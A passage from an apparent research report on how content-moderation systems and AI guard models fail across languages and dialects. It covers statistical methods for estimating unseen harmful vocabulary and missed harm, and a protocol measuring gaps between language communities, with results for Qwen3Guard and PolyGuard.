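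Of 83 Tamil respondents who gave a reason why a platform removed their post, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence them and only one thought it did not understand their language. But platforms often gave no clear explanation, so the respondents were guessing. Governments in India and Sri Lanka also ask platforms to remove posts, and some platforms ban support for the Tamil Tigers, a defunct armed group. One interviewee said that platforms removed photographs of shopfronts bearing the common name Prabhakaran, also the name of the group's leader. If that account is correct, the system matched a name without regard to meaning, and a user could easily mistake the error for censorship.

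Surveys also miss penalties that users can't see. A TikTok moderator could mark a video as "hard to find", which kept it out of search results without removing it. People who suspect this kind of restriction may be right, but views can fall for other reasons.

*Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) reuses the survey and interviews from the earlier Quechua study, so it is only partly independent of that study. It adds an analysis of comments about Quechua women on TikTok and YouTube. Thakur found that women were more likely to report harassment.

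### Too little data, or company choices?

Platforms told Elswah and colleagues that automated moderation in these languages was difficult and expensive because training data was scarce. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) examined that explanation in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewing 22 AI specialists who work on the same four languages or on Indian languages in general. Twelve were university staff or students, and four worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

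The shortage of training data is partly real. Quechua researchers are often building the first dataset of its kind, and volunteers need months to label even part of it. Tamil, Kiswahili and Quechua also build long words from many parts, so any one form of a word may be rare. One researcher described software that strips words down to their roots before classification. It reduced a Tamil word for a body part, common in sexual harassment, to the word for "sprout", so the classifier did not flag it. More text alone would not correct that error, because the software removes the word's meaning before the text reaches the classifier.

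The interviewees also described decisions that made the shortage worse or had little to do with it:

| Area | What interviewees reported |
|---|---|
| Access | Meta, X and Reddit restricted researchers' access to posts, and TikTok limited its research access to the US and Europe |
| Staffing | One company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring; another had Kenyan moderators label Kiswahili dialects they did not understand |
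| Priorities | A former Meta employee said that the safety team put the US first, since Western markets brought in most of the revenue |
| Sources | One company used an old Arabic dictionary, and Quechua tools relied on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts |

Restricted access to posts makes it hard to follow changes in vocabulary. A Kiswahili researcher described how people in Kenya used the word for "spots" to stir up hatred around the 2007 election. By the 2022 election they had switched to phrases from a popular song. The researcher had no access to old or recent posts, so could not study the change. Other researchers found that Google Translate handled outdated Sheng, a youth language that mixes Kiswahili and English, better than its modern forms.

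Companies hold the posts that outside researchers lack, and the company employees said they could easily access them. A shortage of raw text therefore can't fully explain weak systems inside those companies, at least for languages with tens of millions of speakers. A shortage of labels could, but the number of labels a company has depends largely on how many it pays for. A lack of text is a more convincing explanation for Quechua, which has perhaps 8 to 10 million speakers and several very different varieties.

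Moderation sometimes fails because of both technical weaknesses and staffing decisions. One employee said that their company tried to send posts to moderators who knew the language, but the language-identification software was often wrong. Hiring more Tamil speakers won't help much if the software labels Tamil written in Latin letters as English.

Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 article reporting that 87% of Meta's worldwide budget against misinformation went to the US, where only about 10% of its users lived. That is roughly 60 times as much per user as in the rest of the world. The figure is old and doesn't cover hate speech or threats, but little other evidence about priorities goes beyond interviewees' impressions.

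The interviews can't show how much of the problem each cause explains. Many of the specialists need funding or data from the companies they criticise, which gives them a reason to stress company decisions, though company employees made some of the same points. Several of the technical complaints are about older models such as XLM-RoBERTa and may no longer apply to the best current systems, but the complaints about staffing and access don't depend on the model.

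### Facebook in Myanmar

Moderation failures can contribute to violence, but it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from poor language coverage. In 2017, about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled mass violence in Myanmar. Facebook was spreading rapidly there at the time, and by 2018 it had an estimated 20 million users in a population of 50 million, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

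ICT4Peace's *Social Media Democracy and Conflict in South Asia* (2025) reports two Burmese-speaking moderators for more than 20 million users. It gives no year for either number, and they may come from different years. It also describes Facebook's recommendation systems as fuelling anti-Rohingya content and points to ethnic tensions that go back generations. More Burmese-speaking moderators could have removed more of that content, but they could not have stopped the recommendation systems from promoting the rest.

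Facebook commissioned and paid for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by the consultancy BSR, which carried it out between May and September 2018 and kept editorial control. Warofka (2018), summarising the assessment for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, reports that BSR concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to foment division and incite violence. Facebook agreed. The conclusion covers the company's efforts as a whole, not only those related to language.

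BSR urged Facebook to keep developing a team that understood Myanmar. In a statement republished by Scoop as *Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, the company said it had set up such a team and planned to employ at least 100 native speakers to review posts. A hundred reviewers would be a large increase from two, and would mean one for every 200,000 of the 20 million users. But a staffing target doesn't show how much more harm the reviewers caught.

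Elswah and colleagues also name Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, among the places where poor moderation contributed to violence. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not separate language coverage from other causes, so their account can't show what better coverage would have prevented.

### Changing only the language of the policy

Outsiders can learn more about a guard model when they can run it themselves. Pakzad and Nissani (2026) did this for the software company Mozilla.ai in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to guide interviews, and prepared matching versions in Farsi. Three chat models answered all 60 questions, producing 180 answers.

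Three guard models then judged whether each answer complied with a policy for helping asylum seekers, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. Only the policy's language changed, so the two verdicts should have matched.

| Guard model | Verdict | Answers with a different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | Score from 1 to 5 | 3 of 180 (2%) |
| Glider | Score from 0 to 4 | 78 of 180 (43%) |
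| GPT-5-nano | Complies or does not | About 27 of 180 (15%) |

For FlowJudge and Glider, a score counts as different only if it changes by at least 2 points. The GPT-5-nano figure is an average over three runs, but the researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random variation rather than an effect of language.

FlowJudge was consistent partly because it gave nearly every answer a high score. It rated Mistral Small's answers about 1.2 points higher than a human rater did in Farsi, but only 0.4 points higher in English. An operator who relied on FlowJudge would be more likely to miss a poor answer in Farsi than in English. There was almost no difference between the languages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers the human rated more highly.

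The guard models also gave faulty reasons for their verdicts. Glider's criticism of one answer cited terms that did not appear in it, and its reasoning in another case relied on the user being Syrian, although the question did not mention nationality. Unsupported claims like these were more common when the policy or conversation was in Farsi.

Recognizing other risks required knowledge of the user's situation. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for a tourist but can be dangerous for someone fleeing their own government. A guard model that processed Farsi perfectly could still approve the advice if neither its training nor its policy covered this danger.

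The test can't provide a miss rate. When the researchers reduced the human ratings to pass or fail, only 7 of the 180 answers failed. The only human rater was one of the researchers. The Farsi questions were translations, not messages in asylum seekers' own words, so the test didn't measure how the models handle slang or dialect. Its most useful result is that translating a policy can change a guard model's verdicts, which an operator can check before using the translation.

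### What platforms publish by language

Platforms are much better placed than outsiders to measure errors by language, because they hold the posts and the moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staffing and the accuracy of their automated systems for each official EU language.

That leaves out all four languages in the Center for Democracy & Technology's studies, even when the speakers live in Europe. It also leaves out differences within a language. A single figure for German could hide a gap like the one in *Not Safe for All*, where OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German. If a platform calculates accuracy only from posts its software removed, the figure will include false alarms but not the harmful posts the software missed.

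Meta states that its regional teams maintain lists of slurs for particular markets, but it is less clear which outside experts they consult. Tattle, an Indian group, publishes a list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages for moderators and researchers, but the Center for Democracy & Technology could not establish whether companies use such lists.

Meta's newer multilingual systems may have fixed some of the problems that moderators described. The interviews for the four-language studies ended in April 2025, before Meta announced these systems, so they can't show whether the systems fixed those problems.

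## How can we estimate the harmful language a system does not know?

A platform can estimate how many harmful expressions its systems and moderators have never come across, how often people use them and how many harmful messages go undetected, even though it cannot list the expressions themselves. Most of the methods need a random sample of messages, because the messages a classifier flags cannot include the harmful ones it misses.

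### Distinct terms and their occurrences

Term coverage is the share of a community's distinct harmful expressions that a system recognises, while occurrence coverage is the share of all uses of those expressions that it recognises. The two can differ widely because a few expressions are very common and a great many are rare.

Shakespeare's vocabulary shows how far a list's term coverage, the share of distinct words it includes, can differ from its occurrence coverage, the share of all word uses it accounts for. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) reports that the known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. Only 846 of the distinct words appear more than 100 times. A calculation from the published counts gives a list of those 846 words a term coverage of under 3% but an occurrence coverage of 78%. Adding every other word that appears at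 least twice would raise occurrence coverage to 98% but term coverage to only 54%, because 14,376 words appear just once.

Harmful expressions probably vary less in frequency than Shakespeare's words do, because his most common words include "the" and "and". But the health forums that Tse and Soergel studied showed a pattern similar to Shakespeare's.

Occurrence coverage is the better guide to how much harm gets through overall, but like overall recall, it can be high even when the system fails completely for a small community.

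### How often will an unseen term come up?

In a hypothetical example, annotators who know a community's language read a random sample of its messages and record 1,000 occurrences of harmful expressions. They find 300 distinct terms, 120 of them once and 40 twice. A list of these 300 terms covers all the harmful expressions recorded in the sample but will cover a smaller share of those in later messages.

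The Good-Turing formula estimates the gap. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good (1953) published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, with credit to Turing. The share of future occurrences that will fall on unseen terms is approximately

terms seen once ÷ occurrences in the sample = 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%

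To see why, let p be one term's share of all harmful occurrences. The chance that the term is absent from N random occurrences is (1 − p)ᴺ. The expected share belonging to unseen terms is therefore the sum, over all terms, of

p(1 − p)ᴺ

The chance that a term appears exactly once is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all terms gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by N leaves the sum of

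p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

The two sums are almost equal when N is large, so we can use the terms seen once to estimate the share of unseen terms.

Good extended the formula to terms that appeared a few times. Terms seen once should account for 2 × 40 ÷ 1,000, or 8%, of future occurrences, so about 20% will be terms that the annotators saw once or never. The 20% figure is more relevant to a classifier that needs several examples to learn a term. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the same idea to assess machine-learning systems in general, counting any situation with too few examples as a blind spot.

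The 12% is an estimate from a fairly small sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies Good-Turing to types of failure that testers have not yet seen, and gives an upper limit that holds whatever the mix of common and rare types. With 1,000 occurrences and 95% confidence, the limit is 16 percentage points above the estimate, or 28%. Cutting that margin to 2 points would take about 64,000 occurrences. The limit is deliberately cautious. When the unseen share is tiny, even a small margin in percentage points can be a large relative error, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about how common the terms are.

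The formula also depends on future messages resembling the sample. Efron and Thisted warn that their predictions for newly found writing by Shakespeare would fail if it were all business letters. A sample of forum posts may be a poor guide to what people tell a chatbot, and no sample contains words that people have yet to coin.

Annotators must also decide what counts as one term. If they treat "lunga" and "loonga" as separate terms, more terms will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Separating them may be right for a classifier that handles the spellings differently, but a chance typing error would inflate the estimate in the same way. Biologists have a similar problem when errors in reading DNA are mistaken for new species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* deals with this by estimating the number of species seen once instead of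 using the observed count.

Nor is the 12% a miss rate, because a classifier may know expressions that the annotators never saw.

### How many terms are missing?

The same counts give a minimum for the number of distinct terms. The method, called Chao1, comes from the statistician Anne Chao's 1984 work. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) shows that it follows from Good-Turing for a closely related kind of data, and the same reasoning works here.

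The 120 terms seen once should together account for 8% of future occurrences, which is an average of 0.067% each. Terms that the annotators never saw are presumably no more common than that. Since the unseen terms together account for 12%, there must be at least 12 ÷ 0.067, or about 180, of them. In general,

total terms ≥ observed terms + (terms seen once)² ÷ (2 × terms seen twice)

which gives 300 + 120² ÷ 80 = 480. If no term appears exactly twice, the division is impossible, and *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes a version that avoids the problem.

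The list of 300 terms therefore covers about 88% of occurrences but at most about 63% of terms. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% interval of about 410 to 590 for the estimate of 480 terms, allowing only for chance variation.

The true total could be much higher, because the estimate is close only if the unseen terms are about as common as those seen once, and many may be far rarer. Applied to Shakespeare's counts, Chao1 suggests that he knew at least 23,800 words he didn't use. Efron and Thisted used more of the counts and estimated a minimum of 35,000. They also explain why nobody can calculate a maximum. If Shakespeare had known a million extra words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the known works, we would expect to see only one of them.

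A lower bound is still useful, because evidence that at least 180 terms are missing gives a moderation team a reason to keep collecting. *Saved in translation*, which applies Chao1 to medieval literature, describes a reliable lower bound as preferable to an inaccurate estimate of the total.

### Comparing two lists

Sometimes nobody has a random sample, but two groups have each compiled a list. In a constructed example, a charity has 200 harmful terms, a university has 150, and 60 terms are on both lists. The charity has therefore found 60 of the university's 150 terms, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the terms in use, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4, or

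200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two lists together contain 290 distinct terms, so about 210 would be on neither. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to count patients missing from medical records. A slightly adjusted formula, used in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, gives a total of 497 terms, with a 95% interval of roughly 420 to 580.

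That interval is valid only if four assumptions hold. The set of terms must stay the same while both groups work, the groups must be able to tell when two entries are the same term, the lists must be independent, and every term must have the same chance of getting onto a given list. Vocabulary breaks the last assumption because both groups are more likely to know a common insult than a rare one. Their lists therefore overlap too much, and the estimate comes out too low.

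Shared sources make the underestimate worse. If both groups copied terms from the same online glossary, the lists might share 100 terms instead of 60. The estimate would then fall to 300, and the 250 distinct terms on the lists would look nearly complete. Two language models trained on much the same web pages could produce lists with the same problem. If instead one group interviewed teenagers and the other interviewed pensioners, the small overlap would make the estimate too high.

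Groups that don't copy each other can still search in the same places. In *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, outreach workers carried out two separate counts. They were told to search beyond their usual areas, but they probably drifted towards familiar places both times. Researchers looking for slang would have a similar problem if they all searched the same popular forums.

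*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that two lists alone are not enough to test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. A third list helps most if its compilers found their terms in a different way.

### How many harmful messages get through?

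Users and platforms care about messages, and a team can estimate how many harmful messages its classifier misses without identifying any terms. In a hypothetical example, a classifier checks 1,000,000 messages and flags 2,000. Moderators review all 2,000 and find that 1,600 (80%) are harmful. They then read a random sample of 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged messages and find 4 harmful ones.

Four in 5,000 is 0.08%, which suggests about 800 harmful messages among all those the classifier passed. Estimated recall is

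1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 800) = 67%

The number of harmful messages in a sample varies by chance. At the 95% confidence level, finding four is consistent with a true average of about 1.1 to 10.2 per sample. The classifier may therefore have missed about 220 to 2,040 harmful messages. The 95% interval for recall runs from 44% to 88%, so we can't tell from this sample whether the classifier catches most harmful messages or less than half of them.

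Real evaluations have produced intervals just as wide. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) reanalysed a 2009 test of software that searches for documents relevant to lawsuits. One team's estimated recall was 78%, with an interval from 45% to 93%. The conventional calculation had given an impossible upper end of 107%.

Small samples also tend to overstate recall. Webber describes a search with a true recall of 25%, for which estimates would average 31% if reviewers checked 100 documents that the search retrieved and 100 that it did not. If reviewers find no missed documents in their sample, estimated recall is 100%, so a team that evaluates its own work has an incentive to check as few documents as possible.

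*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises the common claim that a random sample of 385 has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, explaining that the margin for recall is several times larger. In the constructed example, a sample of 385 unflagged messages would contain no harmful ones about 73% of the time, and the moderators would then conclude that the classifier had missed nothing.

### Sampling rare harm

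The number of harmful messages that reviewers find matters far more than the number they read. If larger samples contained harmful messages at the same rate as the first, the results would be:

| Unflagged messages read | Harmful messages found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4 | 67% | 44–88% |
| 20,000 | 16 | 67% | 55–78% |
| 80,000 | 64 | 67% | 61–72% |

Reviewers can save work by dividing the unflagged messages into groups, or strata, and sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 600 of the 800 missed messages are among the 20,000 with scores just below the threshold, and the other 200 are scattered among the remaining 978,000. If reviewers read 1,000 from the first group and 4,000 from the second, then scale up each result separately, the standard error of the number missed falls from about 400 to about 250. A simple random sample would need about 13,000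 messages to achieve the same standard error.

A classifier may give a very low score to a threat written in unfamiliar words, so a team that samples only messages near the threshold will overlook vocabulary blind spots. The team has to keep reading messages that the classifier labels safe, even though most of them are harmless.

Pinterest uses a more flexible version of this approach. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year, estimating the share of views that go to prohibited content. The system is more likely to sample items with more views or higher risk scores. It then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Even items with risk scores near zero can be sampled,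 but a single harmful one can shift the estimate considerably because its weight is so large.

Labelling mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If 0.1% of content is harmful, and reviewers recognise 90% of it but wrongly label 0.1% of harmless content, the measured rate will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. The same false-positive rate would add about five false alarms to the four genuine finds in the constructed example and pull estimated recall down from 67% to 47%. Dobi and colleagues correct for such errors when they become large enough to matter:

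true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (reviewers' recall − false-positive rate)

This correction requires a good estimate of the reviewers' recall. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged messages contained eight threats, but the moderators recognised only four because they did not know the dialect. The classifier's true recall would then be about 50%, and reading more messages would not correct the estimate.

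Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items and checks its decisions against human ones, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone. If the labelling model and the people checking it share a blind spot with the classifier, the estimate will count the missed harm as harmless. Knowing a prior decision can also bias reviewers, so *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns against showing them how earlier reviewers or software classified a document.

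### A day on Twitter

The largest public test on a random sample of posts, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), drew on about 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 original tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

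On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The researchers tested Perspective API, open hate speech classifiers and two small language models on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. They measured average precision, which is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. The overall averages were 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. These are the results for Perspective API, with 95% margins of error for the random tweets:

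| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% ± 5.6 |
| English | 95.1% | 53–59% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% ± 6.0 |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% ± 4.4 |
| Indonesian | No test | 65.5% | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | No test | 31.4% | 6.5% ± 3.8 |

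The English range reflects two different figures in the paper.

Much of the gap may come from the rarity of hate, which lowers precision even if the miss rate stays the same.

The results on human review give a better idea of how much hate the classifiers missed. If moderators had reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would have seen only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reviewing 10% would have shown them 70% to 90% in most cases, but only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day.

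Many of the highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, perhaps because they contained the same swear words as hateful ones. The classifiers did better where the groups attacked in academic datasets matched those attacked on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples), but not significantly better where more labelled data existed. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in one sample (German), yet academic datasets often neglect it. A classifier's training data may therefore contain few of the expressions people use in political hate.

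The true miss rates could be higher than the measured ones. All three Spanish annotators came from Mexico, so they might have labelled an insult known only in Argentina as neutral. Random sampling left few hateful tweets to test on, with just 31 in the Kenyan sample. Tonneau and colleagues chose their classifiers in August 2024 and had no access to platforms' private systems, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how well current systems perform.

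### Good scores on known terms

A test built from known terms gives no information about how a system handles unknown ones. Suppose a system recognises 99% of occurrences of the 300 terms in the constructed sample. Those terms account for about 88% of future occurrences, so the system's occurrence coverage is

0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × u

where u is the share of occurrences of unseen terms that it recognises. A word list made from the sample has a u of 0 and an overall coverage of 87%. A language model that has learned the other terms elsewhere might have a u of 0.99 and a coverage of 99%. Both systems get the same score on the 300 known terms.

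Performance on known problems didn't predict performance on random tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' English results either. An open Facebook model beat Perspective API on HateCheck, with an average precision of 98.7% compared with 95.1%, but on the random tweets it scored 4.2% and Perspective scored 10.1%. Both systems classified the same tweets, so the rarity of hate can't explain why their order reversed.

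Testers can estimate u by collecting a second random sample of 1,000 harmful occurrences. About 120 of these should involve terms absent from the first sample. Running the system on those 120 would give an estimate of u to within about 9 percentage points, provided the annotators recognise the new terms.

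## How should gaps between language communities be measured?

Classifier scores are hard to compare across language communities because one language's test set may be harder or less reliable than another's. Some language will also always have the lowest score, even if the classifier serves every community equally well.

In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues published a protocol for measuring gaps between language communities, and tried it on five systems in eleven languages. Its main result is the gap between the best- and worst-served communities, which an average would hide. Of the three authors, Sabadin and Harding founded and help run Tuteliq, which sells harm detection, and Kingston advises it. They tested no Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the result for every test case.

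### Do false alarms and misses share a cause?

Researchers usually study over-flagging as a fairness problem and missed harm as a coverage problem. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both come from judging a message by its wording instead of by what it does. A classifier that has learned to associate a slur with abuse will flag a friendly use of it. It will also pass "don't tell your mum about our chats" when an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, because none of the words is harmful. An older sibling might send the child the same message about a surprise present.

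Reducing either false positives or missed abuse may increase the other. For example, raising the threshold for flagging posts in a dialect protects harmless posts but lets through more of the abuse aimed at its speakers. If a test reports only false positives, that change would look like an improvement.

The evidence that over-flagging and missed harm share a cause is mostly indirect. Over-flagging is best documented in dialects of English, and missed harm in languages with little online text, so the two bodies of evidence concern different speakers. Local training reduced both errors in the Taiwanese guard model, which is consistent with a shared cause. But the result is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the original model had learned too little Taiwanese Mandarin.

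The researchers also predict that a system trained to recognise acts, such as asking for secrecy or demanding payment, would perform more evenly across languages, because people commit these acts in every language. Nobody has tested this, because test sets for grooming, coercion and scams don't exist. The system would still have to understand each language, and annotators' culture would still affect what they count as harmful. The system would also need to analyse more of people's private conversations. Research on how groomers behave comes mainly from English chats between offenders and adults posing as children.

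### What the protocol requires

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Native speakers write or check the cases | Translated text differs from what people write |
| Each harmful case has a harmless counterpart with similar wording | A system can't pass by reacting to words alone |
| Testers report misses, false positives and ranking for each variety | One error rate can hide the other |
| Testers report the gap between the best- and worst-served varieties | An average hides the communities at the bottom |
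| Some harmful cases contain no slurs, swearing or other marked words | Word lists can't catch them |
| Cases include mixed languages and scripts where people use them | Most tests leave these out |
| Testers state who labelled the cases and how they settled disagreements | Outsiders may misread a community's speech |
| Testers keep the cases out of training data and replace them regularly | Systems may memorise old cases, and vocabulary changes |

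The protocol measures ranking with AUC and compares it with the balanced accuracy of native speakers on the same cases. The comparison is legitimate because the two measures are equal for yes-or-no decisions. For example, an annotator who recognises 95% of hateful cases and 85% of harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and using those answers as scores would also give an AUC of 0.90. Comparing a system with people also accounts for differences in difficulty between languages, provided the annotators were equally careful in each.

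### A gap without unequal service

Suppose a classifier misses exactly 10% of harmful messages in each of ten language varieties, and a tester tries 100 harmful messages in each. By chance, it might miss 6 in one variety and 15 in another. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

With ten results, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 3.08 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is 3.08 × 3, or 9.2 points. Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues give the same figure. These are their expected gaps, in percentage points, when every variety has a true error rate of 10%:

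| Varieties compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A company that tests twenty languages will therefore tend to look less fair than one that tests five, even if their systems are equally good. The measured miss rate for the variety with the worst result will also tend to be too high. In the example with ten varieties, it would average about 15%, although every true rate is 10%. A fresh sample from that variety would give a less biased estimate.

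A permutation test estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce. Software shuffles the results for all the test cases among the varieties, giving each variety as many as it had before. Shuffling breaks any link between variety and result, so any remaining gap is due to chance. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect if the classifier works equally well for every variety. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

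Many test cases come from templates, which are sentences with a blank for a group's name. A system that misjudges one version of a sentence will often misjudge the others, so the software has to shuffle whole templates instead of single cases.

The bootstrap, a more familiar method, doesn't work here. It draws many new samples from the original results, recalculates the gap each time and reports the range covering the middle 95% of those gaps. In simulations with ten varieties, this range never included a true gap of zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the range included it only 64% to 76% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Chance has already widened the gap in the original sample, and resampling tends to widen it further.

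Detecting a real gap takes many test cases. If most varieties have an error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one variety with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per variety. Each combination of error type and harm type needs its own set of cases. A test of ten varieties and four kinds of harm, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases for each combination, would need 16,000 cases, and more if they came from templates.

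### Five systems and native speakers

The trial used the same five systems as the English comparison: a word list, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. The English cases came from HateCheck, and the rest came from *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), which extended that test to ten more languages. Each language had about 140 statements of implicit hate and between 882 and 973 harmless contrast cases, but in most languages the guard models classified only a sample of the contrast cases.

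In 51 of the 55 combinations of five systems and eleven languages, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at separating hateful from harmless statements, by 6 to 55 points on a 100-point scale. Without English, where the test set kept only cases that most annotators agreed on, the same was true of 46 of 50 combinations. The table gives the guard models' AUC and the annotators' balanced accuracy in six of the languages.

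| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French. The French result is due more to the annotators than to the models, whose French scores were ordinary. The annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases as hateful, so the models had a low standard to meet.

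Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify text largely by its wording. That is plausible for the word list and for guard models that flag people who quote hate to reject it. But a low AUC can have other causes. In romanised Hindi, for example, a model may be unable to interpret the sentence.

### Better models, wider gaps

The larger Qwen3Guard model had a much higher average AUC than the smaller one in nine languages (0.81 versus 0.65), but it was barely better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The AUC gap between the best and worst languages was therefore wider for the larger model, at 0.29 compared with 0.20. PolyGuard's gap was 0.33.

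The larger model missed 63.4% of hate in Arabic, compared with 49.7% for the smaller model, and 77.1% in Hindi, compared with 72.1%. It also flagged fewer harmless statements in both languages, so it had mainly become less likely to flag anything. An operator who upgraded based on the average would have left Arabic speakers with less protection against implicit hate.

These are the gaps between the best- and worst-served languages, in percentage points, with the gap that the permutation test would expect from chance:

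| System | False-positive gap | Expected | Miss-rate gap | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 9.9 without Hindi | 11.6 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

The guard models' false-positive gaps are no larger than chance would produce, except that the smaller Qwen3Guard has an unusually low rate in Hindi. Their miss-rate gaps are far larger than chance would produce, even without Hindi. The miss-rate gaps expected by chance are high because the implicit hate in each language came from only about 20 templates.

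Translated training data may partly explain PolyGuard's poor results in Arabic and Hindi, though the trial can't confirm this. *PolyGuard* (2025) acknowledges that automatic translation can change how toxic a text is.

### A system that looks fair because it flags nothing

The word list matched nothing in the Hindi test, which is in Latin letters, so it flagged none of the harmless statements. A report that covered only false positives would rank Hindi speakers as the best-treated community, although the list also missed every hateful statement. The guard models show a milder form of the same pattern:

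| System | Harmless Hindi flagged | Range in the other ten languages | Hindi implicit hate missed | Range in the other ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.0% | 4.3–52.7% | 100% | 54.3–100% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 22.7% | 40.0–49.9% | 72.1% | 15.0–49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 19.9% | 23.0–31.1% | 77.1% | 8.6–63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 56.7% | 58.9–69.0% | 40.0% | 0.7–15.9% |
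| Toxicity classifier | 57.7% | 39.1–61.8% | 18.6% | 18.6–54.3% |

The toxicity classifier missed relatively little Hindi hate speech, so it is possible for software to read romanised Hindi. But the classifier also flagged more than half of the harmless statements.

PolyGuard's Arabic results are the most direct evidence that one language community can suffer most from both false alarms and missed hate. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic statements, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic, nearly three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. The evidence on misses is stronger, because PolyGuard's gap in false alarms between languages was no larger than expected by chance.

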